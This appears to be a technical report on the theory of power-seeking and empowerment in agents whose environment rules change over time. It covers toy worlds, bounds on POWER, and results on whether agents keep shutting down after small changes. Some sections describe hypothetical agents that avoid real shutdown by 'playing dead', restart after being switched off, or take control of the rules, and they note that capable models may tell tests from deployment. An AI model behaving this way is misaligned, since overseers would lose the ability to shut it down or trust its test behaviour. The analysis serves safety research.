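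Even a perfect measure of POWER would not establish whether an agent that seeks POWER disempowers anyone. Thorstad argues that we can't assume at the outset that it does.

### Empowerment, another way of counting

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce a measure of preparedness that doesn't refer to goals. Their example is a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no plans to open a bottle. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into what it senses some number of steps later. In a deterministic world, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach in that many steps, so an agent that can reach eight such states has three bits of empowerment.

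In their Appendix A, Turner and colleagues raise two objections to empowerment. Someone has to choose the number of steps, n, and in one of their graphs empowerment depends on whether n is even, so it has no limit as n grows. They also compare two graphs with the same empowerment for every n. In the first graph, an early choice restricts what the agent can do later, while in the second the two choices are independent. If one early state and one late state carry rewards, only the second graph always lets the agent collect both. POWER ranks the second graph higher for most reward functions.

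Changing rules can cause the first problem too. In the alternating world, an agent that starts in a on date 0 can be in b, c or Off after an odd number of steps, but only in a or Off after an even number. Its empowerment therefore keeps switching between about 1.58 bits and 1 bit as the number of steps grows. POWER avoids this problem in fixed worlds, but not always in changing ones.

Counting whole routes instead of end states is an obvious repair for the second problem, and Turner and colleagues suggest something similar. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) define empowerment over full trajectories and find that it can still be higher when the options are useless. In their example, a person has three steps and wants one of four things. A robot can either give the person working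 control of seven switches unrelated to those goals, or make each goal reachable and freeze the switches. The switches allow 512 distinguishable trajectories and the goals only 13, so empowerment is higher with the switches, even though the person then attains none of the four goals.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. They ranked the states by empowerment, and then by a score that rises with the person's chances of attaining each goal. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Agreement was more likely in these environments because every outcome was something the person might want.

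The power-seeking theorems share this weakness to some extent, since they would count goals about the positions of seven useless switches like any others.

### Corridors that exchange roles

So far the rules have been fixed. Now suppose an agent stands at an entrance, with two corridors and three rooms beyond it. Once the agent enters a room, it stays there. Two maps describe the rules.

| From | Map A | Map B |
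|---|---|---|
| Entry | Corridor 1 | Corridor 2 |
| Corridor 1 | Any of the three rooms | Back to the entry |
| Corridor 2 | Back to the entry | Any of the three rooms |

If either map stayed fixed, the agent could reach any of the three rooms in two steps. Suppose instead that map A applies on even dates and map B on odd ones. An agent at the entry on date 0 moves to corridor 1, but on date 1 that corridor leads back to the entry. The agent returns there on date 2 and repeats the loop forever, never reaching a room. An agent that starts on an odd date gets stuck in the same kind of loop through corridor 2.

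We can see the effect on the agent's choices by adding a fork before the entry, with a rival branch that leads to two permanent rooms. Suppose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. In either snapshot, each of the five rooms is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the corridor branch is best with probability 3/5. In the alternating maps, that branch earns X, the average of two rewards, one for the entry and one for a corridor. Both rival rooms have rewards below X with probability X², so the corridor branch is best with probability equal to the mean of X², which is 1/24 + 1/4 = 7/24, or about 0.29.

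The orbit counts reverse as well. In each snapshot, the three rooms contain a copy of the two rival rooms, so most reward functions favour the corridor branch. In the alternating maps, if a goal favours the loop over the rival rooms, swapping the loop's two states with the two rival rooms gives a goal that favours the rival branch, because choosing the better of two states is at least as good as alternating between them. Most reward functions therefore favour the rival branch. The counts are unequal, for example, in the orbit where one state has reward 0 and the rest have reward 1. There, the rival branch is strictly better in two cases and the corridor branch in none.

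This failure is more serious than the earlier one with living and Off, where the result no longer held but no other result took its place. Here the same conclusion holds in both snapshots, but the opposite conclusion holds in the world made from them.

Empowerment fails in the same way if one calculates it from the current map. Under map A, the agent at the entry has about 1.58 bits of empowerment over two steps. When the maps alternate, its actions make no difference, so its empowerment is zero over any number of steps. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, which seems too strong for an agent that can still move, though for most purposes it is no better off than a dead one.

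### Rooms that appear on no map

Snapshots can also miss options. A canal lock has a gate at each end, and the two are never open together. Someone who considered only which gates were open at a single moment would conclude that no boat could get through, but boats do get through because the gates open in turn.

A small world works the same way. On even dates, the entry leads to a chamber and the chamber leads back to the entry. On odd dates, an agent at the entry has to stay there, while the chamber leads to any of three permanent rooms. An agent starting at the entry would go back and forth forever under the even-date rule alone, and would never leave the entry under the odd-date rule alone. When the rules alternate, it can enter the chamber on an even date and choose any of the three rooms on the next date.

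Against a rival branch with two permanent rooms, this branch would be best with probability 7/24 in the even-date snapshot and 1/3 in the odd-date snapshot, but 3/5 in the actual sequence. An agent planning from snapshots would undervalue the branch on every date.

Control theory has a close parallel in switched linear systems, which move between several sets of linear equations. *Controllable Sequences of Minimal Length for Discrete-Time Switched Linear Control Systems* (2025) uses products that mix the matrices of different subsystems to describe the states such a system can reach. The whole system can therefore reach states that none of its subsystems could reach alone. The parallel is imperfect because the controller also chooses when to switch, while the agent in the lock does not control the gates.

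### Why not overlay the maps?

Temporal graph theory, which studies networks whose links come and go, already has terms for much of this. *The Shortest Temporal Exploration Problem* (2025) defines a path as a route within a single snapshot and distinguishes it from a journey, which can span several. In the lock world, there are journeys to the rooms but no paths.

Waiting complicates the corridor world. *Designing sparse temporal graphs satisfying connectivity requirements* (2026) calls a journey strict if the dates of its links strictly increase. This allows at most one move per date, as in an MDP, but it also lets a traveller skip dates. The agent can't wait in corridor 1, because both maps force it to move. If it could wait there for one date, map A would be in force again and the agent could enter any of the rooms, which would raise the count from zero to three.

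In a non-strict journey, the traveller may cross several links on the same date. This describes an agent that moves much faster than the rules change, and for such an agent the snapshot count is correct. At intermediate speeds, the count can depend on the date of arrival. Suppose each map lasts for two dates, giving the repeating sequence A, A, B, B. An agent that reaches the entry on the first date of a pair gets through to the rooms. One that arrives on the second date finds that its corridor has just changed, and it never gets through.

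*Recognizing and Realizing Temporal Reachability Graphs* (2025) studies graphs that summarise a whole schedule by drawing an arrow from one place to another whenever some temporal path connects them. These graphs leave out the departure date, and the number of reachable options depends on that date.

One could instead overlay all the maps and count what the agent could reach on the combined map, which *Simple, strict, proper, happy* (2022) calls the footprint. In a deterministic world, this count is right if every arrow keeps coming back and the agent can wait anywhere, because the agent can follow any route on the footprint by waiting for each arrow to appear. If the agent can't wait, the count can be wrong. The footprint of the corridor world shows routes to all three rooms.

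Liu, Lin and Chen (2011), in *Structural Controllability of Switched Linear Systems*, find a similar loss of information, but their combined graph errs in the other direction. If the graph passes their test, one can steer the switched system to any state for almost all values of its unknown parameters. But a system can fail the test and still be controllable. They attribute this to the combined graph not recording which subsystem each edge came from, and fix it by giving each subsystem's edges their own colour. Colours would not be enough for an agent that can't choose when the rules switch, because it also needs to know the order in which the rules come.

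Averaging rules from different dates can also badly mislead a learner about which states it can easily reach, even if each observation was accurate when it was made. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, consider a learner that estimates the rules from its last W observations. Even if travel between any two states is quick under each date's true rules, some trips can take on the order of W steps under the pooled estimate.

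Cheung and colleagues also compare the best achievable reward with the sum of the snapshot optima over all dates, where each snapshot optimum is the best long-run average reward under that date's rules. They prove that the best achievable reward, though generally different from this sum, can exceed it by at most an error term that grows with the total change in the rules. This bound doesn't help with the lock, because the rules there change so much that the error term grows as fast as the reward itself. The result also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other under each date's rules, which permanent rooms prevent.

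### Doors that close at random

In the corridor and lock worlds, an agent that knows the schedule can work out exactly which rooms it will reach, but often an agent can't do this. Suppose a branch leads to a lobby with three rooms, and each room's door stays open with probability q, independently of the other doors and of what the agent does. The agent sees which doors are open and then picks a room permanently. If all three are closed, it stays in the lobby and earns 0. The rival branch has two rooms that are certain to be open.

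On average, 3q rooms are open, so an agent that chooses by the expected number of open rooms should prefer the three doors when q is above 2/3.

POWER gives a stricter answer. With independent uniform rewards, the best of k open rooms averages k/(k + 1), which is 0, 1/2, 2/3 or 3/4 for zero to three rooms. Averaging over the possible numbers of open doors gives

POWER = 1 − (1 − (1 − q)⁴)/(4q).

This exceeds 2/3, the POWER of the rival branch, only when q is above about 0.747. At q = 0.7, the lobby has 2.1 open rooms on average, but its POWER is about 0.646. The first open room adds 1/2 to POWER, and each extra room adds less than the one before, with the third adding only 1/12. A variable number of open rooms therefore gives less POWER than a fixed number with the same average.

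A third test is how often the three-door branch is optimal, given that the agent knows its goal but has to choose a branch before it sees the doors. It will take its favourite room if that is open, otherwise its second choice, otherwise its third. If the three rewards in descending order are r₁, r₂ and r₃, the branch is worth

q r₁ + q(1 − q) r₂ + q(1 − q)² r₃.

As in the corridor world, the chance that this beats the better of two uniform rewards is the mean of its square. That chance exceeds 1/2 only when q is above about 0.789. As in the trade-school problem, when q is between 0.747 and 0.789, the three doors give the agent more POWER but are the worse choice for most randomly drawn goals.

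The result also depends on what the agent knows and whether the doors fail together. For each measure, the table gives the value of q above which the three-door branch does better.

| Arrangement | Expected count | POWER | Optimal more than half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate doors, and the agent sees which are open | 0.667 | 0.747 | 0.789 |
| Separate doors, but the agent must pick one without looking | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.913 |
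| One shared door to all three rooms | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.913 |

The expected count is the same in every row. The last two rows also match on the other measures because in both cases the agent gets its favourite room with probability q and otherwise gets nothing.

These thresholds also depend on the reward for being locked out. If the lobby had a random reward like any other state, and the agent stayed there only when every door was closed, the first POWER threshold would fall from 0.747 to about 0.722.

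The shared door matters for a conjecture that Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, made in the comments on TurnTrout's post. She suggests that in a random graph, a state with paths to most other states will usually still have paths to most of them after the graph changes slightly, because other routes exist. If so, gaining power would be a more robust strategy than taking a direct route to one goal. This sounds plausible when three rooms have separate doors, since closing one door leaves two rooms reachable. It wouldn't apply when all three rooms are behind a single door, even though the number of rooms is the same.

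The row in which the agent can't look has a counterpart in work on empowerment. Salge and colleagues show that not knowing which situation it is in can lower an agent's empowerment but never raise it. For example, suppose two buttons lead to two rooms, and a coin toss decides which button leads where. An agent that sees the coin has one bit of empowerment, but one that doesn't has none, because either button is equally likely to take it to either room. With independent uniform rewards, the agent's POWER also falls from 2/3 to 1/2 if it can't see the coin, even though both rooms are still reachable.

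Most published calculations of empowerment also fix the agent's whole sequence of actions in advance, as Salge and colleagues note. That is harmless if the agent knows the schedule and nothing is random, but it would undervalue the lobby, where the agent benefits from looking before it chooses.

No published study seems to examine empowerment under a known schedule of changing rules. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) studies a somewhat related case in a ring-shaped toy world, where empowerment collapses as noise increases and rises when the agent has a skill that makes the outcomes of its actions more reliable. The paper compares rules with different amounts of noise, but it does not follow an agent through a sequence of rules.

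### What to count instead

Options that expire should count for less than permanent ones. Suppose three rooms are certain to be open, but the agent has to leave after L steps and earns nothing afterward. With independent uniform rewards, their POWER is 3/4 × (1 − γ^L). This exceeds the POWER of two permanent rooms only if L is at least 21 when γ = 0.9, or at least 219 when γ = 0.99. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, no finite L is large enough.

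A usable count therefore includes the futures the agent can reach under the actual sequence of rules, weighted by how long they last and how likely the agent is to reach them. Visit distributions already include both weights. At q = 0.7, an agent in the lobby that prefers room 1, then room 2, then room 3 has a 0.7 chance of ending up in room 1, 0.21 in room 2 and 0.063 in room 3, and a 0.027 chance of being locked out. There are six such plans, one for each order of preference, and the rival branch offers only two. But each of those two leads to a single room with certainty, so comparing the number of plans would be meaningless.

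One has to compare the sets of futures themselves. Adding up their weights doesn't work either, because for the three doors the sum is just the expected count. If one set contains a copy of the other, weights included, the pairing argument shows which is favoured, provided the agent's other options don't interfere. Otherwise the answer may depend on the goals. For any q strictly between 0 and 1, if one of the five rooms has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, the three doors are better in three of the five cases. If one room has reward 0 and the others have reward 1, the two certain rooms are better in all five cases, because the agent can always get a reward of 1 there and might be locked out of the lobby.

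Counting options gives exact probabilities when the agent can reach each option with certainty and stay there forever. If one side has k such rooms, the other has m, and rewards are independent and uniform, the first side is best with probability k/(k + m) for an agent that cares about its long-run average reward. The shutdown test counts holdable states in the same way, so its count remains valid under any schedule that keeps those states holdable. Counting whole observation histories also works in deterministic worlds, but only for goals that can value each history separately.

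The number of reachable options matters less when the agent can undo its choices. *Predictive Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information* (2024) measures how long an agent might need, under the actual sequence of rules, to reach whichever state is currently the most valuable. The gap in optimal value between any two starting states is smaller than this time. If this takes at most ten steps, a state with a hundred exits can be only slightly better, over a long future, than a state with one.

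## How much change can a conclusion tolerate?

The conditions of the power-seeking theorems can fail after an arbitrarily small change in the rules. A state's POWER, however, moves only slightly when the rules change slightly, though it tolerates less change as the agent becomes more patient. The worked examples below and the bounds for rules that change over time are derived here from the definitions, while the results for a single change of rules are mostly published.

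### Exact copies are fragile

"Contains a copy" requires an exact match, so a tiny irregularity is enough to break it. Suppose that in the eight-state world every move inside the left room has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in shutdown, and every move inside the right room has a two-in-a-million chance. Then no future in the right room matches staying in L1, so Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 no longer apply to the two rooms, although an agent would hardly notice the difference. Turner and colleagues had this gap in mind when they listed "almost similar" sets of long-run futures as future work.

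The orbit count can also change. In the orbit where one state has reward 1 and the rest have 0, three reward functions favour going left, three favour going right, and the one that rewards only the start is indifferent. Now suppose that, on date 7 only, any move inside the left room has some small chance of returning the agent to the start. The indifferent reward function now favours left, because only the left room offers a way back. The other six still favour the same rooms as before, so left leads by four to three, however small the chance of return and for any γ strictly between 0 and 1. It is no longer true that most reward functions favour going right.

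The goal that tipped this count gains almost nothing by its choice, and the pairing argument shows that such exceptions are always near-ties. Score each future by its discounted reward multiplied by 1 − γ, which gives an average reward per step, and let all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that for every future x in A and every reward function r, some future in B has a score under φr within η of x's score under r. If r favours a over b by more than 2η, then:

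sup_B V(·, φr) ≥ sup_A V(·, r) − η > sup_B V(·, r) + η ≥ sup_A V(·, φr)

So φr favours b. Every orbit therefore contains at least as many goals that favour b as goals that favour a by more than 2η. This is one workable meaning of "almost similar", but it compares only two actions, and a third can still interfere as before.

### How far POWER can move

We can measure a change in the rules by comparing the probabilities that two transition functions assign to each next state, given the same state and action. The total variation distance between these two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences. If it is 0.01, turning one distribution into the other requires moving one hundredth of the probability to different next states.

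Let T be a fixed transition function, and suppose the rule for date k is within distance δ_k of T for every state and action. For a fixed reward function with values between 0 and 1, let V(s) be the best value obtainable from s under T, and W_k(s) the best value obtainable from s on date k in the changing world. Let D_k be the largest gap between V(s) and W_k(s) across all states.

Consider a single action on date k. Its value can differ between the two worlds for two reasons:

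- The next state may have different chances. V is always between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so redirecting δ_k of the probability alters the expected value by at most δ_k/(1 − γ).
- The next state may itself be worth a different amount, by at most D_{k+1}.

Both effects arrive one step later, so both have weight γ. The value of the best action can't change by more than the largest change in the value of any action, which gives

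D_k ≤ γ [δ_k/(1 − γ) + D_{k+1}].

Applying this inequality to date 0, then date 1, and so on bounds D_0. In POWER, the current state's reward cancels and the gap is multiplied by (1 − γ)/γ. Averaging over reward functions can't enlarge it. The result is

change in POWER ≤ δ_0 + γδ_1 + γ²δ_2 + …

If no date's rule is ever further than δ from T, the sum is at most δ/(1 − γ).

In the eight-state world with independent uniform rewards, R1 has POWER 2/3 and shutdown has 1/2, a gap of 1/6. In the worst case, the two values move towards each other and the gap shrinks by 2δ/(1 − γ). R1 is therefore certain to stay ahead if δ is below (1 − γ)/12, which is about 0.0008 at γ = 0.99.

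The sum also covers other patterns of change. If the rules change completely on date 500 and then revert, POWER can move by at most γ^500, which is about 0.007 at γ = 0.99. Steady drift can have a larger effect. If the rules start at T and move a further distance κ away on each date, the sum is at most κγ/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, the same gap of 1/6 is then safe only if κ is below about 1/119,000.

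For a single shift, Pettet and colleagues have already published an equivalent bound, which they call "admittedly loose". They prove that the optimal value of an action changes by at most γηR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward in absolute value and η is the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance. Recentering the rewards to lie between −1/2 and 1/2 turns this into the bound above.

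Frozen Lake, one of the test worlds, shows how little change the bound permits. An agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes. At first it always moves in the direction it intends. When the ice becomes slippery, it does so only a third of the time and otherwise slides to either side. The total variation distance between these transition probabilities is 2/3, which makes the bound exceed 1 for any γ above 1/3. Since POWER is between 0 and 1 for these rewards, the bound gives no information about slippery ice at those values of γ.

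### Is the bound too cautious?

Part of the looseness comes from double counting. The standard argument adds another δ of diverging probability at every step without excluding the probability that has already diverged, so the total soon exceeds 1. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) instead tracks how much probability two worlds still share, which is at least (1 − δ)^t after t steps under the same policy.

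They state the result for one policy in two fixed worlds, but the overlap shrinks no faster if the rule differs from date to date. Since the bound holds for every policy, it also holds for the best value. Converted to POWER, it becomes

change in POWER ≤ δ/(1 − γ + γδ).

At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.50, while the simpler bound is 1. The improvement is slight for small changes, with the guaranteed threshold for R1 and shutdown rising only from about 0.00083 to 0.00091.

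Lobel and Parr's bound cannot be improved in general, because they construct a pair of worlds that reaches it exactly. In one world, an agent stays forever in a state with reward 1, while in the other it has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to a state with reward 0. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that, for learned models of an environment, gains must come from how the model is trained rather than from sharper analysis of this error.

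A particular comparison can still tolerate much more change than the general bound guarantees. With independent uniform rewards, any plan fixed before the agent knows its goal earns 1/2 per step on average, however the rules change, so no state can have POWER below 1/2. If shutdown remains strictly permanent, its POWER is exactly 1/2, and no change elsewhere, however large, can reduce R1's POWER below that of shutdown.

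The order can reverse only if shutdown stops being permanent. Suppose that at each step, an agent in shutdown has a chance δ of moving to a hall with a thousand permanent rooms, while an agent in the right room has the same chance of moving to a cell with no exit. At γ = 0.99, shutdown has more POWER than R1 once δ exceeds about 0.0034. The true limit for this comparison is therefore small, somewhere between 0.0009 and 0.0034.

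### A shutdown that doesn't last

No single δ is small enough for every discount rate, since (1 − γ)/12 shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. A better proof would not remove this limitation.

Suppose that a switched-off agent in the eight-state world has a 1 in 100 chance per step of restarting at the start state. It stays off for 100 steps on average and is certain to restart eventually. It can then reach all its long-run options again, and the delay doesn't affect its average reward, so shutting down first is optimal for every reward function under average reward. Going left or right first is not optimal for every reward function, because an agent that enters a room can't come back. The same is true if the restart chance is one in a billion. Corollary 6.14 no longer applies to shutdown, because the agent can't stay in that state forever.

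Even if the chance of restarting falls toward zero, the agent is still certain to restart as long as the chance falls as slowly as 1/t. This matches the earlier result that a living agent whose chance of shutdown falls at the same rate is certain to be shut down.

For an agent that discounts, the importance of a possible restart depends on how its probability at each step compares with 1 − γ. Lobel and Parr recall a standard interpretation of discounting, in which the world ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. At γ = 0.99, that probability is 1 in 100. If the chance of a restart is also 1 in 100, about half of the agent's discounted future comes after the restart. The table compares three levels of patience.

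| γ | Change guaranteed to keep R1 above shutdown, using (1 − γ)/12 | Share of the discounted future after a restart, at 1 in 100 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0083 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.00083 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 0.000083 | 91% |

If the agent restarts in R1 instead, shutdown's POWER at γ = 0.99 rises from 0.5 to about 0.58. This roughly halves the gap to R1's 2/3, but the order stays the same, even though the restart chance is twelve times the guaranteed level.

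Real shutdowns are rarely irreversible, which matters for any attempt to apply the shutdown results. Whether "off" counts as permanent depends on whether a restart is likely within the time the agent cares about.

### Agents that already shut down

POWER doesn't determine what an agent with a particular goal will do. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent known to shut down in one world will also shut down in a similar one. Krakovna and Kramar instead ask when trained agents will avoid shutdown in a new situation.

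The modeller represents shutdown by choosing a set of safe states that the agent can't leave once it enters. For example, the modeller could count a shutdown as safe only if the agent hasn't first created other agents to carry on its work.

To compare two worlds, they use a bisimulation metric, which treats states as close if they have similar rewards and lead to similar futures. The distance between state s in one world and state s′ in the other is

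d(s, s′) = max over a of [c_R |R(s, a) − R′(s′, a)| + c_T W(P(s, a), P′(s′, a))].

R and P are the first world's rewards and transition probabilities, and R′ and P′ are the second's. The positive weights c_R and c_T add up to 1. W is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. The definition is recursive, because the similarity of two states depends on the similarity of the states that follow, but exactly one d satisfies it. The distance between the two worlds is the largest distance from any state in either world to the closest state in the other.

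If a modeller splits a state into two that behave identically, this metric gives a distance of zero between the old environment and the new one, whereas an orbit count may change. But the metric requires a known reward function, so it supports conclusions about one goal at a time, not about most goals.

### One extra step before shutdown

A policy is ε-optimal if, from every state, it earns within ε of the best possible value. Suppose that in the original world every ε-optimal policy reaches a safe state within N expected steps, wherever it starts. Gunter and colleagues prove that there is then a positive δ, depending on that world, such that the following holds for any second world within δ of it. If no unsafe state in the second world lies within √δ of a safe one, every ε/2-optimal policy there reaches a safe state within N + 1 expected steps. They add that choosing a smaller δ allows any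 shorter delay in place of the extra step, and any tolerance below ε in place of ε/2.

The proof first merges states that behave identically, then matches the states of the two worlds. This matching is unambiguous if δ is less than half the smallest distance between merged states. A policy that is nearly optimal in the second world is also nearly optimal in the first, with a slightly larger allowance, so it must shut down promptly in the first world. The matched transition probabilities are close, and the expected time to shutdown depends continuously on them.

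The theorem guarantees that a suitable δ exists but not that it is large enough to be useful, as Gunter and colleagues acknowledge. A simple example shows why δ may have to be very small. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of shutting down at each step, it takes 1,000 steps on average to shut down. Lowering that chance by one in a million, from 0.001 to 0.000999, raises the average by about one step.

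The definition of safety is also undemanding, since an agent can satisfy it while resisting shutdown for a while. Any world becomes safe by this standard if every action is given a 1/N chance of leading to shutdown, a change that is tiny when N is large. Given enough time, the agent will shut down however small that chance is, just as a small chance of restarting eventually undoes every shutdown in the restart example.

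### Playing dead

The condition that no unsafe state may closely resemble a safe one is essential. Gunter and colleagues show this with a world that has one terminal state, where reward is 0. They add a state that imitates the terminal state, and redirect every move that used to end in the terminal state to the imitation. An agent in the imitation can choose an action that earns a reward of δ, keeps it there with probability 1 − δ, and returns it with probability δ to a state from which it can earn more.

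With the chosen weights, the distance between real shutdown and its imitation is at most δ/(1 − γ + γδ), the same expression that limits the change in POWER. This distance can be made arbitrarily small, yet nearly optimal policies in the new world never reach real shutdown. They follow the same path as before, enter the imitation, wait there for a long time and eventually resume. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead" and compare it to behaviour that researchers have observed in digital organisms in evolution experiments.

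This outcome is easier to produce than it sounds, because the construction removes every move to real shutdown, so no policy could reach it. The theorem's guarantee also fails in a milder version that keeps the real terminal state available and adds, at each exit, a second action leading to the imitation. The imitation is worth slightly more than 0, so an optimal agent chooses it. Some nearly optimal policies would still shut down properly, but the guarantee must hold for all of them.

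The playing-dead and restart examples show the same weakness. In the restart example, the environment switches the agent back on, while in the playing-dead example, the agent chooses a state from which it can return. In both cases, a probability too small to matter over a few steps determines the outcome over many steps.

### Language models and other fixed policies

Gunter and colleagues' other result drops the assumption that the agent is nearly optimal. It covers a fixed policy whose action probabilities change smoothly with its input. They have language models in mind, so the policy is the model and the actions are the tokens (words or parts of words) it may produce. Each state combines an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents an input inside the model, with facts about the world that the model can't observe.

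A change to this world has two parts: the embeddings may move, and the transition probabilities may shift. Gunter and colleagues combine them into one number, weighting the movement of embeddings by the number of states and by how sharply the model's output can respond to it. They then show that, for small enough changes, the probability of eventually reaching a safe state falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

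(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × the number of safe states.

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the unsafe states from which shutdown is still possible. A larger λ means the agent leaves those states more slowly. With one safe state and λ = 0.9, the multiplier is 110, so a change of size 0.0001 lowers the guarantee by at most about one percentage point. With λ = 0.99, the multiplier is 10,100, and the same change leaves no guarantee. The size of a change is the sum of differences over all states and actions, so tiny shifts in a large model can also add up to a change too big for the bound to be useful.

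The limit works in only one direction. A small change can raise the probability of shutdown from 0 to 1, for instance by adding a slight chance of shutdown to a state that the agent would otherwise never leave.

This version is more practical because one can estimate the shutdown probability by running the model many times in a test environment instead of calculating distances between all states. But Gunter and colleagues expect it to become harder to use as models improve. A more capable model can better distinguish a test from real deployment, so its embeddings of the two will be further apart, though engineers could measure that separation.

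### One shift or continuing drift

Both results compare two worlds, each with fixed rules, so they cover a single shift, such as a move from testing to deployment, but not rules that keep changing while the agent acts.

Applying the first theorem repeatedly doesn't fill the gap. In the form with ε/2 and N + 1, ten successive shifts would shrink the tolerance to about a thousandth of its original size and add ten steps to the expected time. Each shift would also require a new δ, since δ depends on the starting world. And each guarantee would cover only agents that are nearly optimal for one snapshot, while an agent that plans for the whole sequence may follow a policy that is far from optimal in every snapshot, as in the canal lock example.

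Putting the date into the state looks more promising, because the metric can compare worlds with different numbers of states. The dated world could serve as the second world in the comparison, provided that it is finite and its rules always stay close to those of the first. However, one step of the published proof requires distinct states to be well separated, and the dated copies of a single state are almost indistinguishable when the rules change only slightly. The proof would need repair before it covered even this mild drift. As of autumn 2026, no later work seems to have extended these stability results to continuing change.

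## What if the agent or others can influence the change?

If an agent can influence how the rules change, the current rules become part of the state, and controlling them can be another way to keep options open. In a small example below, taking control is the better choice for most goals if the agent gives up little to do so. Other learning agents are harder to account for because they may respond to what the agent does. The calculations about doors and car prices are original to this report, as is one explanation of the published gridworld results.

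### Wedging the doors open

Suppose each door in the earlier lobby with three permanent rooms independently jams shut for good with probability 1/2 before the agent arrives. From a hall outside, the agent can walk on, or it can wedge all three doors open as it goes. Either way, it reaches the lobby on the next date and chooses among the open rooms as before.

Once the state includes the doors, the transition function is fixed. Wedging leads to the lobby with all doors open, and walking on leads to each of the eight door settings with probability 1/8.

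Suppose the rooms have independent uniform rewards and being locked out earns 0. By the earlier formula for randomly closing doors, walking on gives an expected POWER of 17/32, or about 0.53. Wedging raises it to 3/4, the average value of the highest of three rewards. No action could do better, because Turner and colleagues prove that a state's POWER can't exceed the average value of the highest reward anywhere in the world.

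Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the rooms' rewards in descending order. An agent that keeps walking can expect r₁/2 + r₂/4 + r₃/8 per step in the long run, which is at most 7/8 of r₁. An agent that wedges the doors gets r₁ per step. Wedging is therefore strictly better for every goal that gives some room a positive reward and no room a negative one. This is a much stronger result than one that holds "for most reward functions".

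### A goal that likes being locked out

The result weakens if being locked out has its own reward, r₀, and the agent can stay in the lobby only when every door is shut. Walking on then earns an extra r₀/8, and it is strictly better than wedging when

r₀ − r₁ > 2(r₁ − r₂) + (r₁ − r₃).

Walking on is therefore better only if the locked lobby's reward, r₀, exceeds the best room's reward by a margin that grows as the other rooms get worse. With room rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, r₀ must be above 0.9.

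For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, only the rewards of the three rooms and the locked lobby matter. Walking on is strictly best only if r₀ is higher than all three room rewards. By the same count as in the shutdown test, this holds for at most a quarter of the ways of reassigning the rewards. With independent uniform rewards, walking on is best with probability 1/32.

The published theorems don't give this result, even though the enlarged world is finite and has fixed rules, because neither set of futures contains a copy of the other. An agent that walks on ends up in a random room, while one that wedges the doors can reach any room with certainty. The count still works because the average of four rewards can't exceed the highest of them.

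If the agent could also stay in the lobby when the doors were open, wedging would never be worse for any goal. Tarsney argues that claims about instrumental convergence are most likely to predict behaviour when agents can gain absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that can choose freely among all the possible endings has this kind of power on a small scale. He also proves that any notion of power that could serve as a convergent instrumental goal leaves some pairs of options unranked. A drawback is enough to make wedging hard to rank.

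### What control is worth

Suppose wedging the doors reduces the agent's reward by c on every later step, and being locked out again earns 0. Wedging is optimal when c is less than r₁/2 − r₂/4 − r₃/8. The table shows how often wedging is optimal when the rewards are independent and uniform.

| Cost per step | Chance that wedging is optimal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 87.5% |
| 1/4 | 33% |
| 3/8 | 4% |
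| 1/2 | 0% |

Agents that value few outcomes will give up the most reward for control. If only one room has reward 1 and the rest have 0, wedging is worth up to 1/2 per step, because the door to that room would otherwise jam half the time. If all three rooms have reward 1, wedging is worth only 1/8, the chance that every door jams.

With a penalty of 1/4, the better action differs between orbits if we again reassign rewards among all four places. When one place has reward 1 and the others 0, wedging is better for three of the four reward functions and walking on is better for the other. When one place has reward 0 and the others 1, walking on is better for all four. Neither action is therefore better for most reward functions in every orbit. This result also depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying them all by ten would make the same penalty minor.

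Wedging the doors might also take extra steps during which the agent earns nothing, but this delay does little to deter patient agents. If being locked out earns no reward and no rewards are negative, an agent with γ = 0.99 would still wedge the doors for every goal that rewards being in some room, even if this took up to 13 extra steps. At γ = 0.999, it would accept up to 133.

Control of the rules is also worth much less if the doors don't jam permanently, because its value here comes more from the permanence of the change than from its randomness. If each door opens or closes afresh on every date, an agent in the lobby can wait for its favourite room to open. At γ = 0.99, waiting loses it about 1% of that room's value, so wedging can't gain it more than that.

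### Another agent as part of the environment

Doors may close because someone closes them. The usual model of several agents acting in one world is a Markov game, in which, as *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) defines it, the next state depends on the joint action of all the agents. With two agents, let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the chance of reaching s′ when they take actions a and b in state s. If the other agent follows policy π_t on date t, the first agent faces the transition function

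T_t(s, a)(s′) = Σ_b π_t(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b).

The game's own rules, P, never change here. If the other agent's policy is also fixed, T is fixed and the first agent faces an ordinary MDP. If the other agent is learning, its policy π_t changes, and so does T_t.

Suppose a porter decides which doors stay open. If the porter gradually learns to close more of them regardless of what the agent does, the agent faces the same problem as with doors that grow stiffer over time. But if the porter learns from the agent's behaviour, the agent's actions affect the rules it faces later. If the porter learns by a fixed rule, a modeller can include the porter's memory in the state.

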